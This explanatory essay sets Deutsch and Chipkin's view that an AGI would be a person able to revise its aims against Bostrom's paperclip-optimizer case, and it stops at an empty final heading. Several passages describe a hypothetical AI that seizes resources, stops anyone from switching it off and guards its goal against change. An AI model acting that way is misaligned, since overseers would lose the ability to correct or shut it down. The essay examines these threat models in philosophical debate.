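# Logan Chipkin's argument that an AGI would be a person, not an alien optimizer

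## Logan Chipkin's work and the philosophy behind the argument

Logan Chipkin is a writer in Philadelphia and the president of the Conjecture Institute, a nonprofit that promotes the ideas of the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch. One of those ideas is that a real artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could think about anything a human can, would be a program that creates explanations. It would be what Deutsch calls a universal explainer, able to understand anything that can be understood. Humans are universal explainers too, so an AGI would be a person, able to question its own aims. On this view, the fear of a machine that pursues one alien goal with superhuman skill, and never questions whether the goal is good, is based on a misunderstanding of minds.

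Deutsch made this argument before Chipkin did. A search of Chipkin's essays, podcast and newsletters found no text that sets it out at length, and the closest thing to a signed statement by Chipkin on AGI is a few lines in a fundraising appeal. The detailed premises therefore have to come from Deutsch and Deutsch's other readers. Chipkin has said much more about the theory of knowledge behind those premises.

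### Essays, a podcast and an institute

Chipkin came to philosophy from the sciences. The magazine Quillette, which has published five of Chipkin's pieces, lists a BA in physics and a master's in biology on its author page, *Logan Chipkin*. Physics has remained prominent in Chipkin's work. In late 2024 Chipkin was publishing an introduction to classical mechanics on Substack, chapter by chapter. In *Constructing the universe*, for the website iai.tv, Chipkin interviewed the Oxford physicist Chiara Marletto about constructor theory, Deutsch's proposal to restate the laws of physics in terms of which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why.

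These are the texts and recordings that bear on the AGI argument, in rough order of date:

- 2019: Chipkin, in *Fallible Animals*, a podcast that ran to 23 episodes by 2023, began with solo episodes on Popper's philosophy. The third, "Progress as Error-Correction", has the thesis that science advances by removing errors from a picture of the world that remains conjectural throughout.
- Some time after November 2019: for episode 11 Chipkin talked with Carlos De la Guardia, an amateur AGI researcher. Going by Chipkin's description, they discussed how to live with unpredictability, how to disagree productively, and effective altruism. AGI itself is not among the listed topics, and no other episode is about it either.
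- Early 2022: Chipkin interviewed Deutsch about the universal constructor, a machine that one could program to cause any physically possible transformation.
- By January 2025: *The Sovereign Child*, by Aaron Stupple with Chipkin, applies the same theory of knowledge to parenthood and makes a case for giving children freedom. It had sold 18,000 copies by then.
- February 2026: a course module by Chipkin for the Conjecture Institute, "The Paths to Adopting an Idea", on why errors, problem solving and rationality relate to one another less simply than common sense suggests.
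- 2026: the fundraising appeal, which Chipkin signed with Stupple and David Kedmey.

Chipkin and Stupple are cofounders of the Conjecture Institute, which named its first fellows in March 2025. It publishes books, runs courses and supports research, some of it in fundamental physics. Its advisers include Deutsch and Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect. In their appeal for the Institute, the three signatories list the ideas with which they hope to correct humanity's errors, including freedom in parenting, "creativity in artificial general intelligence" and knowledge creation in economics. They add that De la Guardia, now one of their fellows, is applying their theory of knowledge to the problem of how to create an AGI. This commits Chipkin to the view that building an AGI is in large part a problem about how knowledge grows,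 but not yet to the view that an AGI would be a person or that a superhuman paperclip-maker is impossible.

The Conjecture Institute went further in August 2026, when it released a profile of De la Guardia with an unsigned summary. The summary rules out more efficient algorithms, more computing power and better language models as routes to AGI, and proposes universality, problem-solving and explanatory knowledge instead. Chipkin may well agree with all of it, but it can be attributed only to the Institute.

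One remark in the podcast notes bears more directly on the argument than anything in the appeal. Introducing the universal constructor interview, Chipkin reports that Deutsch has since named disobedience as "by far the primary reason" that humans and their societies aren't universal constructors. A universal constructor carries out whatever program it gets. People might in principle bring about the same range of transformations, but they can refuse. If that is right, a being can have unlimited reach without reliably following anyone's instructions. Someone who believes this about humans could easily come to believe it about an AGI, though the remark itself is Deutsch's and is only about people.

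The parenting book contains related ideas. Someone who thinks children learn through their own guesses will be wary of controlling what they may think, and Deutsch is similarly wary of controlling what machines may think. Introducing *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), the editor describes Deutsch as pleading for AGI to be free to go its own way and to conjecture. The editor adds that several other contributors to the same volume would consider this dangerous.

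### Conjecture and criticism

Critical rationalism is Popper's name for the view that knowledge grows by guessing and eliminating errors. Popper rejected the common idea that scientists collect observations and then derive theories from them. No number of observations implies a general law, because the next one may contradict it, but a single failed prediction implies an error in the theory or the test. So people start with a problem, guess at a solution, and look for faults in it by argument and, where possible, by experiment. A solution that survives this criticism is still a guess. In *Critical Rationalism*, Lester states the doctrine in its starkest form, that theories never become more probable by passing tests.

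Chipkin's own example, in the third episode of the podcast, is the Solar System. Copernicus put the Sun near the centre and kept the planets on circles. Kepler spent years trying to fit Mars into a scheme of circles and got to within eight minutes of arc of the best observations, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. The observations were more accurate than that, so he abandoned the scheme and eventually tried an ellipse. He could not have derived the ellipse from the observations alone, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of recorded positions. Newton then guessed at a force that weakens with the square of the distance, which would explain both the ellipses and falling stones. His theory also turned out to be flawed, because it could not account for a small drift in Mercury's orbit, and Einstein's theory of gravity did better.

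Einstein also mattered to Popper as a contrast to Freud and Adler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper heard Einstein lecture in Vienna and was struck that Einstein's theory had testable consequences that could have refuted it, whereas the psychoanalysts had framed theirs so that evidence could only confirm them.

Many philosophers reject the claim that tests never raise a theory's probability. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a theory T after some evidence E is P(T) × P(E|T) / P(E), so a theory becomes more probable when a surprising result that it made likely is observed. Popper answered that a universal law covers infinitely many cases and so starts with probability zero, which no evidence can raise because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Few people who reason with probabilities accept that universal laws start at zero.

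The AGI argument can probably do without it. The argument needs only the weaker claim that data don't produce explanations unaided. The formula doesn't help the critics against that claim, because it only reweighs theories that somebody has already proposed. The critics can reply that a machine could start with every computable hypothesis, give the shorter ones more weight, and adjust the weights as data come in. Ray Solomonoff worked out the mathematics of this in the 1960s. However, no computer can carry out the full calculation, so a real machine still needs some way of coming up with candidates. Much of the disagreement between Deutsch and the critics is about whether that has to be anything like human creativity.

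The science journalist John Horgan has more practical doubts. He attended Rat Fest, the Philadelphia conference that Chipkin hosts, in September 2025 and then republished a review of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Horgan (2025), in *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch*, admires the account of conjecture and criticism but complains that Deutsch, who rejects appeals to authority, constantly defers to Popper. Horgan also thinks that physics has stalled because it lacks money for gigantic accelerators, without which theorists drift into speculation that nobody can test. This second complaint is compatible with Popper's account of how knowledge grows, but it matters more here because it implies that any mind, including an AGI, would have to wait for its experiments, however powerful it was.

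### Explaining and predicting

Deutsch thinks the guesses that matter are guesses at explanations. An explanation is an account of what is there, how it works and why, unlike a rule that only yields correct predictions. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) writes that the purpose of science is to discover what the world is really like, not to make predictions.

A tide table shows the difference. Someone with enough past records of a harbour can predict the times of its high tides very accurately without knowing why the sea rises. But the table is useless for a harbour with no records, and it would be wrong if engineers dammed the estuary. Someone who knows that tides are caused by the gravity of the Moon and the Sun, and that they depend on the shape of the basin, can work out something about both cases, and even about the tides on a planet nobody has visited. Deutsch calls this quality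 of an explanation its reach.

A sceptic could object that this is still only a difference in how much gets predicted, and ask what an explanation would add if a device already gave the right answer about every harbour, dammed or not, on every planet. Deutsch considered a version of this objection in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), where he imagined an oracle that can predict the outcome of any experiment. Engineers could learn from the oracle that their spaceship would explode on launch, but they would still have to work out why and think of a better design. This is a good reply if the oracle only answers the questions people put to it. It is weaker if a system could also generate millions of designs and test each one with the oracle, which starts to look a little like conjecture and criticism. Defenders of Deutsch's view would then ask where the designs come from, and whether the system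 could recognise a problem that nobody had set it.

This distinction is important to the argument about AGI. If intelligence is fundamentally very good prediction, a machine might become more and more intelligent without having anything we would recognise as a point of view. But if intelligence is the creation of explanations, the machine has to be able to find fault with its existing ideas, and it becomes harder to say which of them would be exempt from criticism.

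### The machine that wants only paperclips

Much of the writing on the dangers of AGI starts from a different idea of intelligence. According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it in 2008 as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their mathematical version adds up the agent's expected score over every computable environment and gives simpler environments more weight, much as Solomonoff did with hypotheses. The definition leaves out explanations and where the goals come from.

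An optimizer is the purest form of this kind of agent. It has a fixed measure of value, U, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each available action, it multiplies each outcome's value by its probability given that action, P(outcome | action) × U(outcome), and adds up the results. Then it takes the action with the highest total.

The standard example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. Suppose it chooses the plan with the highest expected number of paperclips, and it has two options. It can run its factory as the owners intend, which yields a million paperclips for certain. Or it can try to seize the world's steel, which has a one in a hundred chance of yielding a trillion paperclips and yields none if it fails. The expected number is a million for the first plan and ten billion for the second,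 so the machine tries to seize the steel. People who wanted the steel for something else count only to the extent that they affect the number of paperclips. The machine also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it makes no paperclips when it is off. None of this requires malice. Bostrom thinks more intelligence would not fix the problem either, because almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).

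In that calculation, each new observation changes the probabilities but not U, and the machine never considers whether paperclips are worth wanting. A critical rationalist would find it strange for a mind to lack this step. Chipkin, Stupple and Kedmey include "the role of error correction in morality" among the Institute's ideas, and if people can discover that they are wrong about what is good, then aims can be criticized, as theories can. For some readers of Deutsch, this has been enough to overturn a long-held fear. One of them, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*…, describes believing for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat, and now attributes the mistake to the philosophy of knowledge, prediction and personhood behind that belief.

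Someone who takes the paperclip machine seriously will answer that it could fully understand the criticism and still carry on, because the criticism would not change which plan makes the most paperclips.

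## Why an AGI would be a universal explainer and a person

Deutsch would answer that a machine able to understand the criticism fully would no longer be that kind of machine. To understand an argument is to create an explanation of it, and he thinks anything that can do this is a person, who can reconsider what it wants. The reasoning has four premises:

1. A universal computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Alan Turing worked this out in the 1930s, and Deutsch builds on it in the essay "Creative Blocks" (2012).
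2. A human mind is a program that can create any explanation. This is Deutsch's claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people universal explainers.
3. No kind of understanding lies beyond that reach, so a machine's mind could exceed a human's only in speed and memory. Deutsch argues for this in the same book and again in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*.
4. Anything with this capacity is a person, whatever its material. Deutsch uses the word this way in both works.

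The closest claim to these premises in Chipkin's own work is that humanity can create any object that the laws of physics allow. *Lords of the Cosmos*, his book with Khemani, makes this claim, according to the publisher's description. People would have to be able to learn how to make all those objects, so the claim at least fits the idea that nothing is beyond human understanding.

Only the statement about universal computers is a theorem. The claims about the reach of human minds are conjectures. The statement about persons is a definition, but Deutsch draws moral conclusions from it that need their own defence.

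### From computers to brains

Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. He showed that one such machine could read another machine's table from its tape and carry out the same steps, so a new task needs a new program but no new kind of computer. Deutsch's everyday example is the chip in a washing machine. It is a universal computer because manufacturers found it cheaper to program a general-purpose chip than to design special circuits. With enough extra memory, it could run a chess engine, though slowly.

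In "Creative Blocks" (available on the Oxford Martin School's website), Deutsch traces the possibility of AGI to a deep property of physical law: a universal computer can imitate the behavior of any physical object, including a brain, as closely as anyone likes. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he says that this was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s, using the quantum theory of computation. The proof assumes that the world obeys quantum theory. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that brains use undiscovered physics that no computer could imitate, but few others agree.

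If Deutsch is right, some program would do everything a brain does, but the proof doesn't show how to find it. When Deutsch put the argument to the psychologist Steven Pinker, in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Pinker objected that no engineering company would achieve AGI just by building a universal computer. Deutsch agreed, and said that such a computer mainly lacks the knowledge in its program.

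### Can people explain everything?

A washing machine's chip is a universal computer but explains nothing, so Turing's result alone can't account for the reach of human thought, which must come from the program that human brains run. Deutsch calls the distinctive functionality of human brains "qualitatively different from all other functionalities", in a passage discussed in the LessWrong thread *Creative blocks*.

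*The Beginning of Infinity* compares human thought to a number system. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, while ten digits can write every whole number because a digit's value depends on its place. Deutsch calls this kind of change a jump to universality, and he thinks human thought made one. Once people can guess at anything and criticize anything, including their own methods, they aren't restricted to particular subjects. The analogy makes the conjecture easier to grasp, but while we can prove that the digits cover every whole number, nobody can prove that people can reach every explanation, because nobody knows how the program that creates explanations works.

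Deutsch also argues from prehistory that creativity evolved because it helped people copy their elders, which would explain why humans had it for hundreds of thousands of years and invented almost nothing. Someone learning to make fire by watching another person cut a groove in some wood and gather kindling has to guess what each step is for, and that guess is an explanation. In a 2025 interview, Sana Labs' *David Deutsch*, he says that apes can copy simple acts but fail when the purpose gets complicated. This is a plausible account of how a general ability could arise from a narrow benefit. But it doesn't show that the ability is universal, because it is equally consistent with people being unable to understand anything much beyond quantum theory.

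The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that creativity is all or nothing. In *David Deutsch*, he gave the example of a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle, although it has never seen another cat do so. That looks like a conjecture followed by a test, and if cats have a little creativity, humans might have more without having all of it. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for dealing with unfamiliar branches, which also works on handles. He added that another cat in the same circumstances would do the same thing, and that no cat can tell a story. He may be right about the cat, but it is hard to tell from the outside whether new behaviour in an animal or a machine comes from creativity or from a clever existing program.

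The neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris suggested to Deutsch that a superintelligent alien might have no more success teaching us than we would have teaching quantum computing to a chicken. In *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), Deutsch replied that explanations are information and that computation is the only way to process information, so the alien could surpass us only in speed or memory. If its explanation took up a terabyte and our brains held a tenth of that, we could in principle add the missing storage.

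However, with enough paper, a person could carry out every step of the alien's program by hand and understand none of it, much as the man in John Searle's thought experiment follows rules for arranging Chinese characters without knowing any Chinese. To share the alien's understanding, we would have to be able to learn it. But Deutsch himself suspects that a chimpanzee's brain could hold a human mind only if neuron-scale surgery put it there. If he is right, two brains can run the same programs even though no amount of teaching would give one the other's understanding. There could be a similar gap between us and something else.

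Deutsch would say that chimpanzees can't explain anything, that we can, and that there is no level beyond ours. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he treats the idea of a world that others could understand but we never could as little better than an appeal to the supernatural. He told Patel that his view is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it. He argues that people who claim there is a limit to our understanding don't explain why it exists, so they might as well claim that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier. He added that even if the laws of physics contained a function that no computer could evaluate, physicists could write it down and study its properties.

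It is a good attitude for a researcher, because people who assume a problem is beyond them stop working on it. But it is a much weaker reason to be confident that nothing could out-think us. We may have no explanation of our own limits because there are none, or because, like chimpanzees, we have limits we can't understand.

### Adults who can't read a form

Patel also applied the theory to people with low literacy. In the National Adult Literacy Survey, 21 to 24% of Americans were at the lowest level, which Patel described as being unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Patel suggested that if these people couldn't explain quantum computing, the theory of universal explainers would be wrong.

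Deutsch accepted that brain damage can put such things out of reach. But he thought a quarter of the population was far too many for a hardware fault, so the cause had to be software, meaning a person's ideas, interests and habits of thought. His example was Brett Hall, a populariser of his work, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. But some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate, and soon spoke languages they had never wanted to speak. Someone who has grown up thinking about pride and fear, and very little about logic, would need to absorb a large part of a culture before quantum computing made sense.

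The survey partly supports him. The US Department of Education reported in 1993 that about a quarter of the adults at the lowest level were immigrants, many of whom may have still been learning English, and that nearly two thirds had left school before finishing. It also reported that about a quarter had a physical, mental or other health condition that limited what they could do, so hardware probably contributed to some people's low scores.

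Patel then brought up identical twins who grew up in different families, whose IQ scores he said correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere, and that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait the twins share. Patel pointed out that nobody has identified this trait, which seems a fair complaint given how firmly Deutsch insists that a claimed limit on understanding must come with an explanation. Pinker's comments in Walker's dialogue help Deutsch more. He explained that heritability measures differences within a group of people, and that genes can act indirectly, for instance by leading a bright child to spend more time in libraries.

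Even if Deutsch is wrong about twins, and genes do make some people learn much faster than others, everyone could still be a universal explainer. But a student who would need 300 years to master quantum computing will die without understanding it. The literacy figures therefore don't refute the claim about what people could explain in principle, though they show that it may tell us little about what people will manage in a lifetime.

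### A century of thought in 37 days

The same problem is more serious when one of the minds is a machine. An AGI that thought exactly as well as a good human scientist, but 1,000 times faster, would do a century of thinking in about 37 days. If its owners ran 1,000 copies, they would get 100,000 years of thinking in the same period, though the copies would have to divide up the work, and some problems don't divide well. Harris used a more extreme case, a mind a million times faster than ours that does 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Neither machine would need ideas that a human couldn't understand.

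Deutsch calls it a fallacy to think that better hardware makes AGIs uniquely dangerous, because the same technology will speed up human thought. People have been extending their memories since they invented writing. He told Harris that the machines would have to do one year of extra thinking before they did 20,000 years of it, and that after that first year we could still learn from them or argue with them. He also thinks copying would be expensive, because each running copy needs hardware and a share of its maker's possessions. He and Pinker agree that fast thinkers would still have to wait for the results of their experiments.

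How much this helps depends on what people speed up. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, roughly describes the limit. If a fraction *s* of a job can't go any faster, the whole job can go at most 1/*s* times faster, however quick the rest becomes. If a mathematician has to do 5% of a project in her own head and her computers do the other 95% instantly, she finishes 20 times faster than she would unaided. An AGI that does the whole project 1,000 times faster than she would unaided still finishes 50 times faster than she does with her computers. To keep up, she would need something that speeds up her own thinking, and nobody knows how to build that.

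The rule limits the AGI too. If 5% of a drug project is spent waiting to see whether patients recover, faster thinking can't make the project more than 20 times faster. So the point about experiments is strong for medicine and much of physics, but weak for mathematics, programming or planning a fraud. The cost of copying is also not much of a barrier in the long run. The cheap hardware that is supposed to let humans catch up would also make copies cheaper, while raising another human scientist takes about twenty years.

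Harris asked what would happen if AGI were easier to build than the brain implants. Deutsch found this implausible but didn't claim that anything rules it out, and he accepted a distinction between what must be so and what is "available to us if we play our cards right". His reply on speed concerns what is available. It gives a reason to think humans needn't stay behind forever, but it doesn't show that they would keep up during the first year, when a head start might matter most. How much the head start mattered would depend on what the machines wanted.

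### Explaining without feeling

Deutsch argues that all thinking beings must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, so we can't understand any of them without ideas such as culture, disobedience and morality. He then treats AGIs as having the rights of persons, and in Walker's dialogue he says that making them do huge computations for us would be slavery.

Pinker replied that a machine might solve every problem we gave it with "no one home". Deutsch compared this to Data, the android in *Star Trek* who has emotions only while a chip is plugged in. He asked what that chip could contain except more circuitry of the kind Data already has. He also imagined replacing a brain's neurons with silicon one at a time. If the feeling disappeared while the processing stayed the same, the mind would have to contain something besides computation. He regards that idea as dualism, the belief that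 minds are more than physical.

That last step doesn't follow. Pinker suggested that feeling might depend on the physical material brains are made of, which involves nothing supernatural. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulated calculator really does add. If feeling is like addition, Deutsch is correct that the right program is enough. If it is more like wetness, the program could run perfectly and feel nothing. We can't infer which it is from the universality of computation, and Pinker doubts that anyone will ever find out.

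Many philosophers follow Jeremy Bentham, who held that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer. On that view, an AGI that felt nothing would have no moral claim on us, because nothing that happened to it could be bad for it. A mouse would have a claim, even though by Deutsch's account it explains nothing. Others, closer to Kant, think that a being that reasons about what to do deserves respect for that reason alone. Deutsch needs either something like Kant's position or his own conjecture that explaining always comes with feeling. He told Harris that he finds creativity without consciousness somewhat implausible, but he was willing to suppose it for the sake of argument, and said that such a machine would still have to decide what it wanted.

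So the claim about behaviour could be true even if the moral claim is false. Pinker could be right that switching such a machine off would not be murder, and the machine might still be able to find fault with its orders and refuse to make more paperclips.

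## Whether a person could also be an alien optimizer

A machine that refuses its orders may have a fixed goal of its own. The paperclip machine would also refuse an order to stop. Deutsch's argument requires an AGI to question what it wants, not only what other people want from it. Bostrom thinks a machine could be extremely intelligent and never give up a pointless goal.

### Any intelligence with almost any goal

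In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) treats intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal in its memory, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

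The thesis is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply that people who know how to build a superintelligence could easily give it any goal they like. So the thesis can't be used to forecast disaster or to estimate how likely the first AGI is to want paperclips. Bostrom also thinks a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, would be easier to build into a machine than human values, but that is a claim about engineering and could be false even if the thesis is true.

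The danger comes from a separate claim, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent's goal, it will usually achieve more of it by surviving, keeping that goal, becoming smarter and gathering resources. It needs no instinct to do these things. He points out that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, but people with very different aims do it to keep out of trouble. Even a modest goal can have this effect. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then go on acquiring resources forever to recount them, because each check slightly raises the probability that there are 32. It would stop only if checking had some downside for it or it had something better to do.

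Bostrom gets some support from David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about ethics and still want only paperclips. But Bostrom doesn't rely on this. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate people, a strong enough desire could override them, or a very intelligent machine might never acquire them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this man irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning around that preference.

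Deutsch can accept that a brilliant planner might have absurd tastes, as long as planning is all it does. But he thinks creating new science requires a general ability to criticize ideas, and that anything with this ability could also criticize its own tastes.

### Goals as ideas

One of the clearest summaries of this case comes from an opponent. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* is a long, rough document from around the start of 2021. It names its writer only as Eli, who posts on Twitter as EpistemicHope and had been arguing with critical rationalists on Twitter. Eli first paraphrases their view and reports that everyone so far had agreed it was a pretty good summary.

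On this view, a creative mind's goals are ideas like any others, and it can criticize and improve them. People are born with a fear of heights, but some learn to love skydiving. An AGI would probably start with a few odd inclinations left over from its design, and it could overcome those too. Anyone who wanted to make its values permanent would have to stop it from criticizing some of its ideas, which would either break its creativity or turn it into a kind of slave.

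Protecting one idea from doubt would damage a machine's other ideas. Suppose programmers forbid a machine to doubt that paperclips are good. It studies economics and learns that people want paperclips to hold paper together, and that nobody has any use for a trillion of them. Then it studies psychology and learns how people develop pointless obsessions. Both subjects give it reasons for the forbidden doubt, so the programmers would have to close off more and more of them. This is a good argument against blocking a machine's thoughts, but a much weaker one against a machine that is free to think all of this and doesn't care. A chess player can know that chess is only a game, and even why humans enjoy games, and still want to win.

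Deutsch's readers therefore add that moral knowledge grows the same way scientific knowledge does. On the blog Deep Dish, a writer named Rich argued that any mind able to create knowledge will converge on good moral explanations, so an AGI more advanced than us would also be morally better. Rich thinks it is no coincidence that the abolition of slavery and universal suffrage came in the same era as rapid scientific progress. Chipkin's fundraising appeal mentions error correction in morality but doesn't apply it to an AGI's goals.

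The critical rationalists also expect an AGI to learn from human culture, as children do. One of them suggested to Eli that even AGIs that cared only about understanding the universe would have to cooperate with one another. That would take political knowledge, much of which exists only in how people deal with each other, so the AGIs would want to keep human civilization going. Eli replied that they could probably invent better politics than ours, and that if they did want to study us, they might do it the way we study lab rats, learning from our culture without feeling any affection for us.

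### The paperclip machine reconsiders

If the paperclip machine read a good argument that its goal is pointless, then on Deutsch's account it would look for an explanation of why the universe should contain more paperclips, fail to find one, and take up a better goal. A person might give up a career in much the same way, after realizing they had chosen it only to please a parent.

On Bostrom's account, the machine reads the same argument and understands it equally well, but it decides whether to change its goal the way it decides anything else. Suppose it expects to make ten billion paperclips if it keeps the goal, and a thousand if it starts to care about human happiness instead. It judges both futures by its present goal, so only the paperclips count, and it keeps the goal. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping a goal is in a sense more fundamental than staying alive, because a program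 can copy itself and it doesn't matter which copy pursues the goal.

Bostrom does list cases in which an agent would change its final goal. If nobody will trade with a machine they can't trust, it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let its partners inspect the change. It might also drop part of a goal that takes up too much memory and almost never matters. In both cases the change serves the old goal. Bostrom has more trouble explaining why people who don't particularly like children decide to have one, expecting that they will come to love it. He suggests that they may already want to become someone who cares in that way. Perhaps they do, but it is just as likely that people don't have a fixed measure of value.

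Eli extends Bostrom's reasoning to every mind, including ours. A student considering a medical career might weigh the money, the lives saved and his own happiness. Each of these counts only because he already cares about it. If someone told him to spend his life painting things orange, because then there would be more orange things, he would find nothing wrong with the logic but would ignore the advice. Eli thinks if we trace anyone's reasons back far enough, we reach things they want for no further reason, or a circle of goals that support one another.

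As evidence that such goals are stable, Eli describes a workshop exercise about sex drive. Asexual people generally didn't want a stronger one, and people with a strong one were horrified at the thought of losing it. Eli gives no numbers, and the question on the worksheet was about changing everyone in the world, which people might oppose for other reasons. A follower of Popper would also want to know what could count against the general claim, since Eli can say that an older concern must have been behind any that seems completely new.

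Eli has a better argument about the paperclip machine itself. Deutsch's followers believe that a universal computer can run any possible program, so they need a reason to rule this one out. They could answer that some descriptions don't correspond to any program. For example, no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. A creative mind with a goal it can never revise might be impossible in the same way, but they would have to show where the contradiction is.

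It is hard to see why a creative system couldn't have a fixed goal. Deutsch thinks a program could simulate a hundred human scientists. A simple outer program could collect plans from them, estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce, and carry out the best one. The scientists would be free to think that paperclips are silly, but their opinion wouldn't affect how the outer program ranks the plans. The whole system would be creative and would have a fixed goal. Deutsch could reply that the scientists are slaves and might sabotage the plans, which an uncreative program would struggle to detect. He might be right, but that would make the paperclip machine unreliable, not impossible.

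The goal may be less stable than Bostrom needs, though. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) notes that his defence depends heavily on the idea that a machine's final goals "could be" stable and overwhelming. A machine that keeps creating explanations will keep changing the concepts it thinks with, including its concept of a paperclip. If its original goal doesn't settle whether a simulated paperclip counts, or a microscopic one that couldn't hold any paper, the machine has to interpret the goal, and criticism might influence how it does so. But it could easily end up with a stranger goal than the one it started with.

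### Would it discover that it was wrong?

We can't infer a universal explainer's motives from its ability to understand anything. It could understand why people are kind and also exactly how to torture someone. To conclude that an AGI would become decent, Deutsch's side must assume moral realism, the view that moral questions have true answers that minds can discover. They must also assume that a mind that finds these answers will act on them.

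Hume's argument that no set of facts implies anything about what we ought to do is again the obstacle. In Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, Rich relates Deutsch's answer that observations don't imply scientific laws either, but we can still use them to criticize our theories. Suppose an enslaved man had written a bestselling book in a society that believed Providence intended black people for slavery. This wouldn't have logically refuted the belief, but it would have ruined many people's explanation of why slavery was right.

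This is a convincing description of how people change their minds about morality. It applies to slaveholders because they wanted a justification and had told themselves a false story. The paperclip machine doesn't base its goal on any claim about the world, so there is no false claim for anyone to correct.

Lance S. Bush, who teaches psychology at Cornell, raised a different objection with Rich. People disagree about which moral explanations are best, and Bush saw no reason why criticism should make them converge, any more than it would make them agree on a favourite colour. Rich was unsure about moral realism and didn't argue the point, but he mentioned the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's view that we know directly from experience that pleasure is good and suffering is bad. On her view, an AGI of the kind Pinker described, which is not conscious, couldn't learn this the way we do because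 it would have no such experiences.

The history of moral progress doesn't settle the matter. A realist can say that people discovered that slavery was wrong. Someone else can say that they gradually applied the sympathy and sense of fairness they were born with to more people. Eli takes the second view and thinks our morality rests on instincts that evolved in one species, such as empathy, guilt and a desire to be liked. Eli's example is a story by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about aliens who eat most of their children. Their ancestors punished parents who secretly spared a child, and their feelings of honour and friendship grew out of this, so their word for "good" literally means eating children. If Eli is right, no argument would persuade them, because any argument would have to appeal to something they don't care about. The story is fiction, but a realist has to explain what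 one would say to such aliens.

Moral realism remains a respectable position. About 62% of philosophers in a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers accepted it or leaned towards it. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who used to run a British government programme on provably safe AI, has also moved towards it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he discusses this change and why he has lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5%. Anyone who thinks an alien optimizer can't exist would still consider that estimate much too high.

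Even a convinced moral realist could accept the orthogonality thesis, because, as Bostrom says, an agent might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral truths. Deutsch can answer this, because he thinks there is only one faculty, the ability to create explanations, and an AGI would have it. However, his answer shows only that an AGI could know what is right. It might still not act on that knowledge, just as plenty of people who think factory farming is wrong still eat chicken.

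### Tyrants

Stalin, Hitler and every serial killer were universal explainers, and being able to understand the arguments against murder didn't stop them. Several of Rich's readers made this point, which relies only on human examples.

In Eli's paraphrase, Deutsch's followers accept that an AGI could get stuck on a bad set of ideas, as people do in a neurosis, and that a powerful one might do a lot of damage before it recovered. But they think this is far from showing that doom is the default. In Conversations with Tyler (2021), the economist Tyler Cowen suggested to Deutsch that nature has more or less enslaved us to sex, food and status. Deutsch cited the Oxford martyrs in reply, who chose to burn at the stake rather than give up their side of a dispute that he thinks nobody cares about today. (He thought it concerned Henry VIII's marriage, but Mary I's government burned them for their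 Protestant beliefs.) Evolution had not built their ideology into them, and Deutsch thinks it was also false.

The example shows that people can overcome very strong instincts. But it also shows an intelligent person holding on to one mistaken idea until it kills him, which is close to what Bostrom expects from a machine. Deutsch says that some people in this position lack the creativity to escape a mental trap set by their parents or superiors. If he can say this about every fanatic, it is hard to see what evidence could show that a universal explainer was incorrigible.

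Others reply that the world could survive a bad AGI because it has survived its tyrants. But two of Deep Dish's readers pointed out that human tyrants think slowly, depend to some extent on public opinion, and can end up in prison or dead. Tyrants also share most of their instincts with their victims. Rich conceded that a young AGI might treat us as we treat farm animals. Even after thousands of years of thinking about ethics, humans have killed about two trillion of these animals since factory farming began. Rich later admitted to having no ironclad proof that an AGI would be no more dangerous than a human psychopath, and ended up hoping that nobody builds an AGI for now.

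None of this shows that an AGI could be a pure optimizer. Stalin had many aims, which changed with his circumstances. But people worry about the paperclip machine because it might kill them, and a person with ordinary ambitions and enough power could kill them too.

### Raising an AGI

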